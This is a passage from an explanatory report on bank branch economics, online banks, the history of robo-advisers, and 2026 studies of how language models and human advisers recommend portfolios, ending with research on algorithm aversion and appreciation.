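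The 2026 figures partly support this reading. Chase opened 66 branches in the first half of the year, while the whole country's net gain was only 63. But Chase also closed branches. It reported 5,083 for 2025 and 5,100 in August 2026, so its net gain was probably closer to 20, though the second number looks rounded. Chase matters a great deal to the net figure, but other banks opened most of the new branches, since 261 opened nationally in the second quarter alone.

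Smaller banks are also betting on branches. Northeast Bank in Maine plans to open a branch in Bangor and renovate its existing seven to attract deposits (Reosti, 2026, *Maine bank hopes branch makeovers will attract deposits*). Fifth Third, a regional bank from Ohio, opened its first Alabama branch in August 2025 and plans 15 in Huntsville and Birmingham, the same two cities Bank of America has chosen. Lake told investors in February that competitors' strategies were now "shockingly similar" to Chase's. If several banks expand in the same growing cities, each should expect fewer deposits than it would get alone, and some of these branches will probably close. Chase's deposit share fell 0.2 percentage points in 2025, which Lake attributed to a return to normal after the pandemic.

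### Banks without branches

Online banks are a stronger challenge to the idea that banks need branches. Forbright, a Maryland bank, gathered more than $4 billion in online deposits in two years and now plans to sell its branches (Reosti, 2026, *D.C. area bank cuts ties with its branches for a digital future*). In the example above, a bank would need 67 branches to collect that much.

JPMorgan has chosen the same approach abroad. Its British bank, launched as an app in 2021, has 2.8 million customers and more than $35 billion in balances, or about $12,500 per customer. It expanded the digital business to Germany in 2026, and PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Eyes Major Expansion of Chase in Europe* (2026) reports plans for at least three more European countries by the end of 2030. So although JPMorgan is opening more branches in the US than any other US bank, it evidently doesn't think it needs them to collect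 deposits.

Online banks find it harder to collect deposits cheaply, because a bank without branches usually has to offer savers a better rate. Suppose an online bank pays 80 percent of the policy rate, while the branch in the example pays a quarter. When the policy rate is 5.40 percent, $60 million of deposits would save the online bank $648,000 a year, less than half of what the branch earns after its running cost. At 0.10 percent, the online bank would save only $12,000, but the branch would lose almost $1 million. With these assumptions, the branch does better only when the policy rate is above about 3 percent.

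The online bank's spending on advertising, software and support would lower the threshold, and a smaller gap between the rates the two banks pay would raise it. Still, the comparison suggests why both kinds of bank can succeed at the same time, and why a long return to near-zero rates would be the hardest test for the new branches. A customer who moves savings to an online bank may also keep a current account at a branch bank, which then keeps the cheapest part of the money.

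A bank can do without branches if it is willing to pay more for its deposits and doesn't depend on lending to local firms or selling advice in person.

### Which customers lose when branches go

Adams and Sherlund found that the average distance to the nearest branch increased most for rural households, reaching 4.24 miles. The number of households with no branch nearby, judged by how far people in their kind of area normally travel, rose from 0.44 million to 0.67 million. Households' choice of banks shrank faster than their access to a branch. Branch changes added about half a mile to the average distance to the third-nearest bank in small towns and rural areas, and a customer who can reach only one bank has less power to bargain over a loan.

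In the 2019 survey, 61 percent of the poorest households with accounts relied mainly on tellers or cash machines, compared with 32 percent of the richest. But only 63 percent of the poorest had visited a branch in the past year, compared with 86 percent of the richest. Sakong and Zentefis asked whether poorer households lived too far from their branches or had less reason to go.

They modelled the number of people from a small neighbourhood who visit a given branch as

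visitors = neighbourhood demand × branch quality ÷ distance^β,

where β measures how quickly visits drop off with distance. Neighbourhood demand covers everything that makes residents likely to visit any branch, such as their wealth or their trust in banks. Access is the sum of quality ÷ distance^β over all branches. Because the model compares visits from the same neighbourhood to different branches, it can separate demand from access. The company that supplied the data had added random noise to protect privacy, so the researchers put the same noise into their simulated visits before matching the two.

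A neighbourhood with twice the median income had 15.5 percent more branch visitors, the net result of 23.0 percent higher demand and 7.5 percent worse access. Residents of poorer areas lived closer to branches but had less use for them, so an extra branch there may not change much unless it offers something people want. Black neighbourhoods had about 5.6 percent fewer visitors than white neighbourhoods with similar incomes and ages, and the whole gap was due to worse access, because branches were farther away. Closing a branch in a Black neighbourhood is therefore more likely to deprive people of a service they would have used.

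The model measures distance from home, so it misses people who use a branch near work. It also can't tell what anyone did inside.

Sakong and Zentefis also cite work by Jiang, Yu and Zhang, which found that branch closures left older depositors worse off. Many older customers could learn to use an app, but they have had less practice and have more to lose from a mistake. The other main group hurt by closures is probably small firms that need loans or have cash to deposit.

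Branch closures do not seem to have pushed many people out of banking. The share of US households without a bank account fell from 8.2 percent in 2011 to 4.2 percent in 2023, while the number of branches was falling, and only 2.5 percent of those without an account gave an inconvenient branch as their main reason. Adams and Sherlund also report that the share of households that banked only through a teller fell from 17.5 percent in 2013 to 3.6 percent in 2023. For those that still do, a closed branch means either a longer trip or learning to bank another way.

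## What automated advice can and cannot do

Robo-advisers sold one part of a financial adviser's job, choosing and running a portfolio, for about a quarter of the usual fee. Many people who used them ended up with better portfolios, but few of the start-ups lasted as independent businesses. Language models can now also hold the conversation with clients that robo-advisers left out, and tests from 2026 show fairly well where the models' advice is sound.

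### From a questionnaire to a portfolio

A new client starts with an online questionnaire. One from the broker Charles Schwab has seven questions, two about when the client will need the money and five about willingness to take risk, according to *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026). The firm turns the answers into a risk score, and the score into a mix of stocks and bonds. *The diversification and welfare effects of robo-advising* (Rossi and Utkus, 2024) examines a service from the fund company Vanguard, whose software assigns each client to one of five "glide paths", schedules that usually lower the share of stocks as the client's goal gets closer.

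The simplest rule for the mix comes from the economist Robert Merton, who published it in 1969:

stock share = expected excess return ÷ (risk aversion × variance).

The expected excess return is how much more stocks should earn each year than a safe investment. Variance is the square of volatility, which measures how widely yearly returns vary. Risk aversion is a number for how much extra return the client wants in exchange for taking risk. If stocks should earn 5 percent more than the safe investment, volatility is 16 percent and risk aversion is 3, the share is

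0.05 ÷ (3 × 0.16²) = 0.05 ÷ 0.0768 ≈ 65%.

A cautious client with a risk aversion of 5 would hold 39 percent in stocks, and a bolder one with a risk aversion of 2 would hold 98 percent. The market assumptions matter just as much. If the expected excess return is 3 percent instead of 5, the share for a client with a risk aversion of 3 drops from 65 percent to 39 percent, and nobody can forecast stock returns precisely enough to rule out the lower return.

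Age does not appear in this rule. One reason to hold fewer stocks later in life is that fewer years of wages remain, and wages from a secure job behave a little like a bond. A 30-year-old with $50,000 saved and future wages worth $500,000 today has $550,000 in total. Sixty-five percent of that is about $358,000, which is more than the savings, so the rule would put all the savings into stocks. A 60-year-old with $500,000 saved and $100,000 of wages still to come would hold $390,000 in stocks, or 78 percent of savings.

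The software then divides the money among particular investments. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-advising* (D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi, 2018) traces the usual method to Harry Markowitz's 1952 work. This method uses each asset's expected return and how the assets move together to find the mix with the highest expected return for each level of risk. For example, if two stock funds have the same expected return, a volatility of 16 percent each, and a correlation of 0.5 with each other, a half-and-half mix has a volatility of 13.9 percent, so the client takes less risk without giving up expected return.

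Small errors in a robo-adviser's estimates can produce extreme portfolios, so firms adjust the estimates towards more moderate values and keep the details private. The resulting portfolio is usually a short list of index funds, which hold every stock or bond in a market instead of trying to pick winners. Barron's (2020) counted five exchange-traded funds in Vanguard's robo portfolio.

### Rebalancing and tax losses

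Price changes soon move a portfolio away from its target mix. Suppose a client starts at the target with $65,000 in stocks and $35,000 in bonds, and stocks rise 30 percent while bonds stay flat. Stocks are now worth $84,500, or 71 percent of the total. Vanguard rebalances when the mix differs from its target by 5 percent or more. If that means percentage points, the software would sell about $6,800 of stocks and buy bonds. A 20 percent rise would bring stocks to only 69 percent and trigger no trade. An adviser could do the same calculations, but software can check every account without adding staff.

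To reduce the client's tax, some services also sell investments that have lost money. If a fund bought for $10,000 is now worth $8,000, the software sells it and buys a similar fund, so the client stays invested and can claim a $2,000 loss. At a tax rate of 15 percent, using that loss against gains elsewhere saves $300.

Most of this benefit is a delay in paying tax. The new fund cost $8,000, so if it recovers to $10,000 and the client sells, the extra tax is also $300. Meanwhile the client can invest the $300, which at 5 percent a year grows to about $489 in ten years, leaving $189 after the tax is paid. The technique is worth nothing in a retirement account, because the US does not tax each sale there.

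### What the questionnaire misses

The risk score depends on answers that people do not give consistently. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Same Person, Different Advice*, analysed a US survey in which the same people answered the same four-level question about financial risk in 2007 and 2009. In 2009, 41 percent gave a different answer. The financial crisis came in between, but the average answer barely changed, so people had not all become more cautious. In another study, with interviews six months apart and no crisis, about a third of people changed their answer by at least two points on a scale from 0 to 10.

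Such changes matter because the portfolio is based on the score. If one step on the scale corresponds to raising risk aversion from 3 to 5, a client with $100,000 would move about $26,000 out of stocks after changing one answer on the form.

A short form about time and risk also leaves out many of the client's circumstances. Someone might bring $20,000 to a robo-adviser while owing $15,000 on a credit card at 20 percent interest. Paying off the card would save $3,000 a year in interest with certainty, far more than any sensible portfolio would be likely to earn on the same money. A human adviser would probably ask about debts, and might learn that the client expects to lose a job or support a parent.

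Human advisers do not always use what they learn about clients, though. Bakshi and colleagues cite earlier research which found that advisers often gave similar portfolios to clients with different profiles.

### What robo-advice did for its users

D'Acunto and colleagues studied a tool that an Indian brokerage introduced in July 2015. Unlike the typical American service, it worked with individual stocks. It loaded a client's existing holdings, considered up to 15 other heavily traded stocks, proposed new weights and placed all the trades if the client clicked a button.

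The tool helped some clients much more than others. Those who had held only one or two stocks roughly doubled the number they owned, and their portfolios became less volatile and earned better returns. Clients who already held more than ten stocks traded more after using the tool and paid more in fees, but their average returns did not improve. Users also became less prone to sell winning stocks while holding on to losing ones. The share of gains they cashed in had exceeded the share of losses by about 2 percentage points, and this gap narrowed by about 30 percent.

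People who try a new tool may have been about to change their habits anyway, so the researchers used days on which the brokerage told its advisers to phone clients and promote the tool. They compared clients who answered and used it during the call with clients the advisers tried to reach the same day but missed. Most of the results held, although the fall in volatility disappeared. The comparison is still not quite a fair experiment, because clients who answered could decline to use the tool, while the missed clients never had to choose. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising* (D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi, 2019), the version published the next year, also found that undiversified investors benefited most.

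Rossi and Utkus studied a service closer to what the forecasters had in mind. They followed more than 55,000 Vanguard customers who had managed their own investments and who joined its Personal Advisor Service between 2015 and 2017. The average portfolio changed a great deal:

| Part of the portfolio | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 56% | 59% |
| Bonds | 25% | 39% |
| Cash | 19% | 2% |
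| Index funds | 46% | 81% |
| International funds | 11% | 31% |
| Yearly cost of the funds | 0.23% | 0.10% |

The average share held in stocks hardly changed, but customers' portfolios became more alike. Before joining, the middle 80 percent of customers held between 25 and 100 percent in stocks, and afterwards they held between 40 and 85 percent.

The Sharpe ratio, the excess return per unit of volatility, rose by 16.1 percent. Almost all of the gain came from lower risk, since volatility fell by 15.8 percent and expected returns fell slightly. Customers who had owned few stocks, few foreign investments or few index funds gained the most. Rossi and Utkus also estimated that customers spent six fewer hours a year on their investments, time worth about $450.

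The service charges 0.30 percent a year, or about $1,220 on the median customer's $407,652, while cheaper funds save about $530. The net cost is around $690 a year, or $240 after counting the value of the saved time. That is probably a good deal for someone who had been holding a fifth of their savings in cash, but a customer who already owned a few index funds would get much less for the money.

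The study follows people who chose to join, so it does not prove that the service caused all the improvement. But the software chose the new portfolios, so the changes in holdings are hard to attribute to anything else. Utkus worked at Vanguard until 2020 and Rossi is an unpaid consultant there, which is a reason for some caution. A human adviser explained the plan to each customer before they enrolled, and the results suggest this made customers more likely to join and less likely to leave.

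The best evidence on automated advice for less wealthy households comes from *Robo advisors and access to wealth management* (Reher and Sokolinski, 2024), which studies a large US robo-adviser that lowered its account minimum. Participation roughly doubled among middle-class households but did not change among poorer ones. Lower minimums and fees evidently don't help people who have nothing to invest.

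### Fifty dollars a year

Robo-advisers also struggled to make money from small savers. A 0.25 percent annual fee on $20,000 is $50. Figures that D'Acunto and colleagues took from the firms' 2017 filings can be used to estimate the revenue from an average client at that rate.

| Firm | Assets | Clients | Average account | Yearly fee at 0.25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betterment | $12 billion | 306,000 | $39,000 | $98 |
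| Wealthfront | $9 billion | 171,000 | $53,000 | $132 |
| Personal Capital | $4 billion | 11,300 | $354,000 | $885 |

Personal Capital also employed human advisers and charged more than 0.25 percent, so its clients were worth more than the table suggests.

A firm offering automated advice has to pay for advertising and sign-up offers before it earns any fees. A client with $20,000 brings in $50 a year, so even if serving that client costs nothing, the firm can spend at most $150 to win them if it wants its money back within three years. Spending $300 would mean waiting six years. By the same calculation, a human adviser who charges 1 percent on $500,000 could spend $15,000 on seminars and lunches to win a client and recover it in three years.

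Robo-advisers could rely on few of these clients to stay for six years. ThinkAdvisor (2016) wrote that the self-directed investors they attracted "aren't sticky". These investors had come for the low price and could leave if a competitor charged less.

Staff costs also left little room for profit. Betterment's 0.25 percent fee on $12 billion in assets produced $30 million a year. Each of the three firms had between 100 and 200 employees, and 200 people at an assumed $150,000 each, including benefits and office space, would have used up all of that revenue. Becoming much larger would have lowered the software cost per client, but growth required advertising.

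Vanguard didn't have this problem because it already had millions of customers. By early 2016 its service had over $36 billion, five times as much as Betterment and Wealthfront combined, although it had been a full product for only about a year. In February 2019 it had $115 billion, compared with $37 billion at Schwab, $16 billion at Betterment and $11 billion at Wealthfront, according to Rossi and Utkus.

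Large brokers could also offer automated portfolios with no advice fee, which start-ups without a bank found hard to compete with. Schwab made up for the missing fee partly by keeping some of each portfolio in cash at its own bank, which earns a spread on it just as a branch does on deposits. If a tenth of a $20,000 portfolio sits in cash and the bank earns 3 percent on it, the bank makes $60 a year, more than the $50 fee a start-up would charge. The client pays indirectly, because cash usually earns less than the stocks or bonds it replaces.

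### What became of the firms

ThinkAdvisor's *Robo-Advisors Came to Slay Industry Giants, but Instead Schooled Them* (2021), by a consultant to wealth management firms, counted Wealthfront and Betterment as the only independent survivors of the first wave of robo-advisers. Most of the others sold themselves to older companies or began supplying software to them. The fund manager BlackRock bought FutureAdvisor in 2015, and its rival Invesco bought Jemstep the following year. SigFig began supplying software to banks. Empower, which runs workplace retirement plans, bought Personal Capital in 2020. Hedgeable, which managed its portfolios more actively than most robo-advisers, closed in 2018.

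Size did not guarantee success with automated advice. In 2024 JPMorgan Chase closed its automated investing service, and Goldman Sachs handed its digital investment accounts to Betterment. JPMorgan, the most profitable US bank, was opening branches with advisers at the same time, so it evidently expected to make more money from human advisers than from a robo-adviser it could promote to its customers almost for free.

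The two surviving firms turned to cash, offering savings accounts that pass customers' money to partner banks. The banks pay a rate close to the central bank's, and the firm keeps part of the interest and gives the customer the rest. The accounts became much more attractive when interest rates rose in 2022 and 2023. Customers don't need to answer a risk questionnaire or sit through a falling stock market to use them, and may put far more into savings than into an unfamiliar portfolio.

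UBS, the Swiss bank, agreed in January 2022 to buy the automated adviser Wealthfront for $1.4 billion, but the two companies called off the deal that September. Wealthfront went public in December 2025. By then it earned more from its customers' cash than from managing their investments, so its survival is weaker evidence of demand for automated advice than it seems. Its reliance on income from cash also leaves it exposed to interest rates, much as a branch is.

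### What happens when people follow a language model's advice

A language model can ask people about their credit cards, a divorce or an ageing parent, and explain its advice in ordinary words. Several research groups have tested the quality of this advice.

For *AI Financial Advice* (2026), Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues asked 1,000 US adults to write the message they would send to a chatbot for help with spending and investing. They gave these messages to GPT-5.2, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They then simulated the lifetimes of people who followed the models' advice, including pay rises, job losses and market crashes, and updated the financial details in the messages each simulated year.

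Following the advice would have moved most respondents closer to what economists recommend. Over 99 percent would have owned stocks, mostly through diversified funds, and the share in stocks would have declined after age 45. Almost everyone over 30 would have built up a reserve of savings. The advice allocated only a few percent to individual stocks, gold or cryptocurrency, although language models are trained on internet text that includes many stock tips and could have recommended more.

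The advice was weaker when circumstances changed. Simulated people who lost their jobs cut their spending too sharply even when they had savings, and retired people spent too little. The models also let portfolios drift with the market instead of rebalancing them, which even the simplest robo-adviser does automatically. A prompt that described the person's finances in full and asked for professional advice based on life-cycle planning improved the spending advice but not the rebalancing. The researchers asked each year's question in a new conversation, so a chatbot with access to earlier conversations might do better.

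The quality of the advice also depended on who was asking. Prompts written by men, by people with more financial knowledge or by people who had used AI for financial matters before led to about 5 percent more wealth at retirement. MIT Sloan put the loss for women and for less financially literate users at roughly $50,000 at age 60. To find out why, the researchers added randomly chosen statements such as "I am a man" to prompts that did not mention gender. About two-thirds of the gender gap in recommended stock holdings came from differences in what men and women wrote, and one-third from the model giving different answers to the same question. Better models could remove the second part, but the first would remain unless the model asked for information that users had not thought to include.

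### How the models compare with human advisers

King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) compares 190 professional advisers with nine language models, including versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude. Each chose from seven portfolios for the same ten fictional wealthy clients. Most of the models chose more cautiously than the professionals and adjusted less to the client's circumstances. Over twenty years, £100,000 grew to about £189,100 under the most cautious AI set-up, compared with £230,700 under the average human recommendation, and the extra caution did little to reduce volatility.

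That 18 percent shortfall is the worst case. An earlier draft by Baeckstrom and Matkovskyy put the typical gap at 1 to 7 percent. Some newer models recommended more risk than the professionals did, and one version of GPT-5.2 closely matched the spread of the professionals' recommendations. The advisers were also biased, as they tended to recommend portfolios like their own.

Before fees, the two outcomes amount to yearly returns of about 4.3 percent for the human advice and 3.2 percent for the most cautious model. A typical 1 percent annual fee reduces the human result to £190,300, which cancels almost all of the gain from the professionals' better portfolios. A robo-adviser that chose the same portfolios for 0.25 percent would leave the client with about £220,000. The comparison leaves out advisers' other work, such as stopping clients from selling in a crash, but it suggests that picking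 a portfolio no longer justifies a 1 percent fee.

### Too much weight on one answer

Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, tested which facts about a client the models use. They invented 1,000 clients whose age, income, savings and other details varied almost independently, and asked four OpenAI models (GPT-4o and three sizes of GPT-5.4) to build each client a portfolio from 20 products. They then trained simple statistical models to predict the recommendations from the clients' details and measured how much each detail contributed. Stated risk tolerance accounted for 57 to 88 percent of the predictive weight for most of the OpenAI models, while income hardly mattered. The full-size GPT-5.4 weighted the details more evenly than the older GPT-4o.

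It is debatable how bad this is. In Merton's rule, once the market assumptions are fixed, risk aversion alone determines how much a client should hold in stocks. But an adviser has a legal duty to consider the whole client, and someone who will need the money for a house next year should not own many stocks, whatever their risk tolerance. Letting the models search the web made their portfolios more diversified. In the GPT-5.4 family, it also made them more alike from client to client, perhaps because the searches led to the same popular products.

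Tobias Pross, who runs the fund manager Allianz Global Investors, has warned that millions of people relying on the same models could crowd into the same trades (Randall, 2026, in *AI's uncomfortable question for advisors*). His firm sells the alternative, professional managers with their own views. The danger would also be smaller if most people ended up in broad index funds than if they all bought the same ten companies.

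Bakshi and colleagues published the most recent test in October 2026. They took 800 real households from the survey with the repeated risk question and asked seven models what share of each household's savings should be in stocks. They asked once with the person's 2007 answer and once with the 2009 answer, and kept everything else the same. For households whose answer had changed, the recommended share changed by 24 to 35 percentage points on average. As a check, they also sent 200 of the prompts twice, unchanged.

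| Model | Average change in advice when the risk answer changed | Average change when the same prompt was repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 24.1 points | 1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 27.4 | 2.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32.2 | 1.0 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 34.3 | 4.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 34.7 | 1.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 34.9 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 35.1 | 0.6 |

The models give consistent advice when the input is identical, which addresses a common worry about chatbots, but they rely too heavily on an unreliable answer from the client. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash allocated no stocks to any of 100 test clients when the client answered 0 on a scale of 0 to 10, regardless of age or wealth.

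Some movement is right, because the answer does carry information. To estimate how much, the researchers used a formula from the theory of psychological testing:

weight on the new answer = (0.47 − 0.21) ÷ (1 − 0.21) = 0.33.

The correlation between people's first and second answers is 0.47, and facts such as age and income already predict 21% of the variation in answers. An adviser should therefore respond to an answer about a third as strongly as if it were a perfect measurement. This would have made the changes in advice 2.4 to 3.3 times smaller. The calculation treats most changes in answers as noise, but some people really had changed their minds after 2008.

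Telling the models that the answer was unreliable helped some of them, but clients who were unwilling to take any risk then got a recommendation of 22 percent in stocks instead of 4 percent. Having the model ask one follow-up question worked much better. When the client corrected the answer, the average change fell from 33.5 points to 1.9, and the model still responded when the client confirmed a real change of mind. The researchers scripted the clients' replies, so real people might be less clear.

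Bobbi Rebell, a financial planner, told the Associated Press (2026) that AI is "not asking you all the questions". That seems a fair description of how the models behave by default, but a poor guide to their limits. A robo-adviser with a fixed scoring rule would have the same weakness, and it would be harder to fix because clients fill in a form instead of having a conversation.

### Who asks, and what the software can do about it

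Many people already ask chatbots about money, but estimates vary because the surveys use different questions. In a Gallup poll of 5,075 US adults in March and April 2026, 18 percent had sought financial guidance from AI tools, according to InvestmentNews' *Advisors, not algorithms, still drive financial fulfillment, says Edward Jones’ David Chubak* (2026). Verasight's *Three-quarters of Americans haven't used AI to manage money or investments* (2026) found that 25 percent had used AI for their finances, and NerdWallet found that 26 percent had asked a chatbot a personal finance question. Choukhmane and colleagues cite industry surveys from 2025 in which more than half of adults in the US and Britain had done something similar. The lower figures are probably closer to what most people would mean by getting advice.

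Fewer people act on AI financial advice than read it. In the Verasight survey, 9 percent had made a decision about saving or spending because of AI, and 5 percent had made a specific investment. Still, 5 percent of US adults is roughly 13 million people, more than forty times the number of clients Betterment had in 2017. Chatbots reached these people without a sign-up bonus because people had already opened accounts for other purposes. They therefore avoid the cost of acquiring customers, which caused most robo-advisers to fail.

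People who use generative AI for investment decisions are mostly young. A survey of British investors by the fund manager Fidelity International found that 36 percent of those aged 18 to 34 did so, compared with 5 percent of those over 55 (International Adviser's *One in four UK retail investors uses AI to inform financial decisions*). Older people hold most of the money, so AI will affect a much smaller share of assets than of investors, at least for now.

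Robo-advisers still have one clear advantage over chatbots because they carry out their own advice. Rossi and Utkus think this matters a great deal. They cite an experiment in which researchers offered unbiased advice to German households, and very few followed it. Someone who asks a chatbot for a portfolio usually has to open an account, buy the funds and remember to rebalance them later, and many people won't do all of that.

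The gap between automated and human advice has started to narrow. *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (Bonk, 2026) reports that ChatGPT gained a Wallet feature in November 2026 that lets its AI agents make purchases for the user. Managing retirement savings is riskier than making purchases, because a mistake can cost more and take years to notice. But an assistant that could talk with clients, choose funds and place trades would do most of the adviser tasks that software could not do in 2015.

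Debasish Patnaik, a partner at the consultancy McKinsey, expects AI to take over much of the advice for the mass affluent, meaning households with substantial savings but less than private banks usually require. He thinks human advisers will concentrate on clients with more than $1 million. This would hurt advisers more than robo-advisers did, because robo-advice start-ups mainly attracted people who had never paid for advice, while a household with $400,000 may be paying an adviser $4,000 a year. So far, many people seem to use chatbots alongside their advisers. Vlad Golyk, who co-wrote a McKinsey report on the subject, told Fortune (2026) that consumers often consult the tools before they meet their adviser.

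## Whether people trust software with their money

Robo-advisers charged about a quarter of the usual fee for sensible portfolios, yet the number of human advisers kept growing. Many people in the industry attributed this to trust. Matthias Memminger, a partner at the consultancy Bain, told The Globe and Mail in 2020 that trusting an algorithm was "a leap of faith" few people would take. Another explanation in the same article was that the young people robo-advisers hoped to attract had little money to invest.

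Economists have a better version of Memminger's argument. It explains why someone might sensibly pay four times as much for an adviser who never beats the market, while Memminger's remark makes clients sound slightly irrational.

### Money doctors

Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny's *Money Doctors* (2015) compares financial advice to medicine. Patients follow a doctor they trust, even for routine advice that any other doctor would give. Similarly, many savers are too nervous to buy stocks on their own and leave their money in the bank. A trusted adviser makes the risk feel smaller, so they invest more and earn more on average, even after the fee. In this account, trust comes from personal relationships, familiarity, advertising and friends' recommendations, not from past returns.

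In the model, two managers offer the same risky investment, and clients can't buy it without one of them. Each client invests

stock share = (expected excess return − fee) ÷ (anxiety × variance).

This is Merton's rule with the fee subtracted and anxiety in place of risk aversion. The client's anxiety depends on who manages the money. A client stays with a trusted but more expensive adviser if

anxiety with the rival ÷ anxiety with the adviser ≥ (excess return − rival's fee)² ÷ (excess return − adviser's fee)².

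Suppose stocks should earn 5 percentage points more than a safe investment, the adviser charges 1 percent and a robo-adviser charges 0.25 percent. The client then stays with the adviser if software makes them at least 41 percent more anxious (4.75² ÷ 4² = 1.41). Cutting the robo-adviser's fee to zero would raise that threshold only to 56 percent, so a cheaper rival wins few clients if they trust it much less than the adviser. Price matters more when people expect less from stocks. If stocks should earn only 3 percentage points more than the safe investment, the threshold for the 0.25 percent service is 89 percent.

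The table applies the model to a client with $500,000, using a volatility of 16 percent.

| Manager | Fee | Client's anxiety | Share in stocks | Expected yearly gain over a safe investment, after the fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 1% | 3 | 52% | $10,400 |
| Robo-adviser, equally trusted | 0.25% | 3 | 62% | $14,700 |
| Robo-adviser, much less trusted | 0.25% | 6 | 31% | $7,300 |

In the model, a client who is twice as anxious investing with software as with a human adviser earns about $3,100 a year more with the adviser, because they are willing to hold more stocks. The adviser in the model charges a fee only on the money in stocks, whereas most real advisers charge on the whole account.

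If both managers set their fees to maximise profit, each charges

fee = θ ÷ (1 + θ) × excess return ÷ 2,

where θ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how unevenly clients trust the two managers. If clients trust both equally, θ is 0 and competition drives the fee down to cost, which the model sets at zero. At θ = 1 the fee is a quarter of the excess return, or 1.25 percent in this example. The usual 1 percent fee corresponds to a θ of two-thirds, though this is weak support for the model, since θ could have been anything.

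The formula does not include the overall level of trust. If people's trust in software and in advisers rose by the same proportion, fees would stay the same. Fees would fall only if the gap between the two closed.

In Gennaioli and colleagues' model, a money doctor can be a fund company or a bank trust department as well as a person. A client might therefore feel comfortable with software from Vanguard but nervous about the same software from a start-up, which would help explain why Vanguard and Schwab overtook Betterment. Clients may care as much about whether they know the firm as about whether the adviser is human.

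Some evidence supports the main mechanism. Gennaioli and colleagues cite a study of retirement savers which found that, among people likely to use an adviser, those who did held noticeably riskier portfolios. Weber, Germann and Loos tested the model in a laboratory in *Trust and Delegated Investing*. Participants first played a trust game, in which one player hands over money and the other decides how much to return. They then took substantially more risk with managers who had returned more, even when those managers charged more. But the experiment compared human managers only with each other, so it doesn't show that software is worse at calming investors.

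Shleifer and Vishny also co-founded a money management firm, and Vishny still had a stake in it when the paper came out. That gives them an interest in a theory that justifies fees, although the theory does not make what clients get for those fees look good.

### How good the trusted advice is

Gennaioli and colleagues cite estimates that mutual funds trail the market by about two-thirds of a percentage point a year after fees. Some studies put the shortfall at 2 points once advisers' fees are included. If the adviser in the example cost 2 percent in total, the client would have to be 2.5 times as anxious with software as with the adviser, rather than 1.41 times, for the adviser to be worth keeping.

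Advisers also have conflicts of interest. Studies cited in *Money Doctors* found that clients who relied heavily on advice traded more and were more likely to buy products that salespeople had an incentive to sell. In another study, advisers steered investors towards funds in fashionable sectors. This may be because advisers can earn more by leaving clients' mistakes uncorrected. In the *Money Doctors* model, a client who wrongly expects technology stocks to earn an excess return of 8 percent instead of 5 will accept a fee 1.6 times as high and invest 1.6 times as much, so the adviser earns 2.56 times as much as they would by correcting the mistake.

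Some advisers believe in the bad advice they give. The economists Juhani Linnainmaa, Brian Melzer and Alessandro Previtero found that Canadian advisers made the same errors with their own savings as with their clients', trading often, chasing past returns and buying expensive funds. The advisers in the King's College London comparison also recommended portfolios like their own, which helps clients only if advisers invest well for themselves.

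Most of this evidence is more than ten years old, and fees have fallen since. According to AltsWire's *Share of Affluent Investors Willing to Pay for Advice Climbs to 68%* (2026), Cerulli found that 38 percent of affluent investors were willing to pay for advice in 2010 and 68 percent in 2025. Cerulli attributed the rise to lower fees, easier access to advice and the spread of advisers with a duty to put clients first. The 2-point shortfall is probably too high for a typical client today, but clients can still lose money with an adviser they trust deeply.

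### Algorithm aversion

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to prefer a human judge to an algorithm that performs as well or better, especially after seeing the algorithm err. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments on this tendency. In three, a total of 921 people used application details to predict how well business school students had done. In the other two, 1,446 people ranked US states by their number of departing airline passengers. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same information. In four of the experiments, the researchers randomly chose whether participants first saw results from the model, from a human, from both or from neither. Participants then chose whether the model's or the human's forecasts would determine their bonus.

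Human errors were 15 to 29 percent larger than the model's for the students and 90 to 97 percent larger for the states. Yet people who had seen the model's results bet on it less often than people who had not. Those who saw both sets of forecasts were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 83 percent of them saw it outperform the human forecasts. Seeing the larger human errors did not put people off human forecasts in the same way.

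People may distrust models partly because they expect too much of them. In the largest experiment, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked only 6 correctly. Seeing a model's results can also have only a modest effect on trust. Among participants in that experiment who thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right, 63 percent bet on it if they had not seen its results and 55 percent if they had.

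Robo-advisers first struggled with the cost of finding clients who had enough money to be profitable. If algorithm aversion were the main obstacle, one would expect them to sign up clients easily and lose them after a year in which their portfolios did worse than a safe investment. Under the market assumptions above, and with a bell curve for returns, that happens to a portfolio with 65 percent in stocks in nearly four years out of ten.

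People seem more willing to trust software when they have a little control over it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts even slightly.

### Algorithm appreciation

People who have not seen an algorithm fail often prefer it. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked participants to make a guess, gave them advice and let them revise the guess. Everyone received the same advice, an average of earlier participants' guesses, but the researchers told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. They measured its influence as

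weight on advice = (revised guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess).

Someone who first guesses that a man in a photograph weighs 143 pounds, hears 163 and moves to 153 has a weight of 0.5.

| Task | Participants | Weight when the label was "algorithm" | Weight when the label was human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of a person in a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Chart position of songs | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
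| How much one stranger would like another as a date | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| The photograph again, with advice from one person or an algorithm | 102 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Another 52 people chose between human advice and an algorithm's advice for the photograph, and 39 picked the algorithm. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the dating experiment, and the researchers expected people to prefer the human advice.

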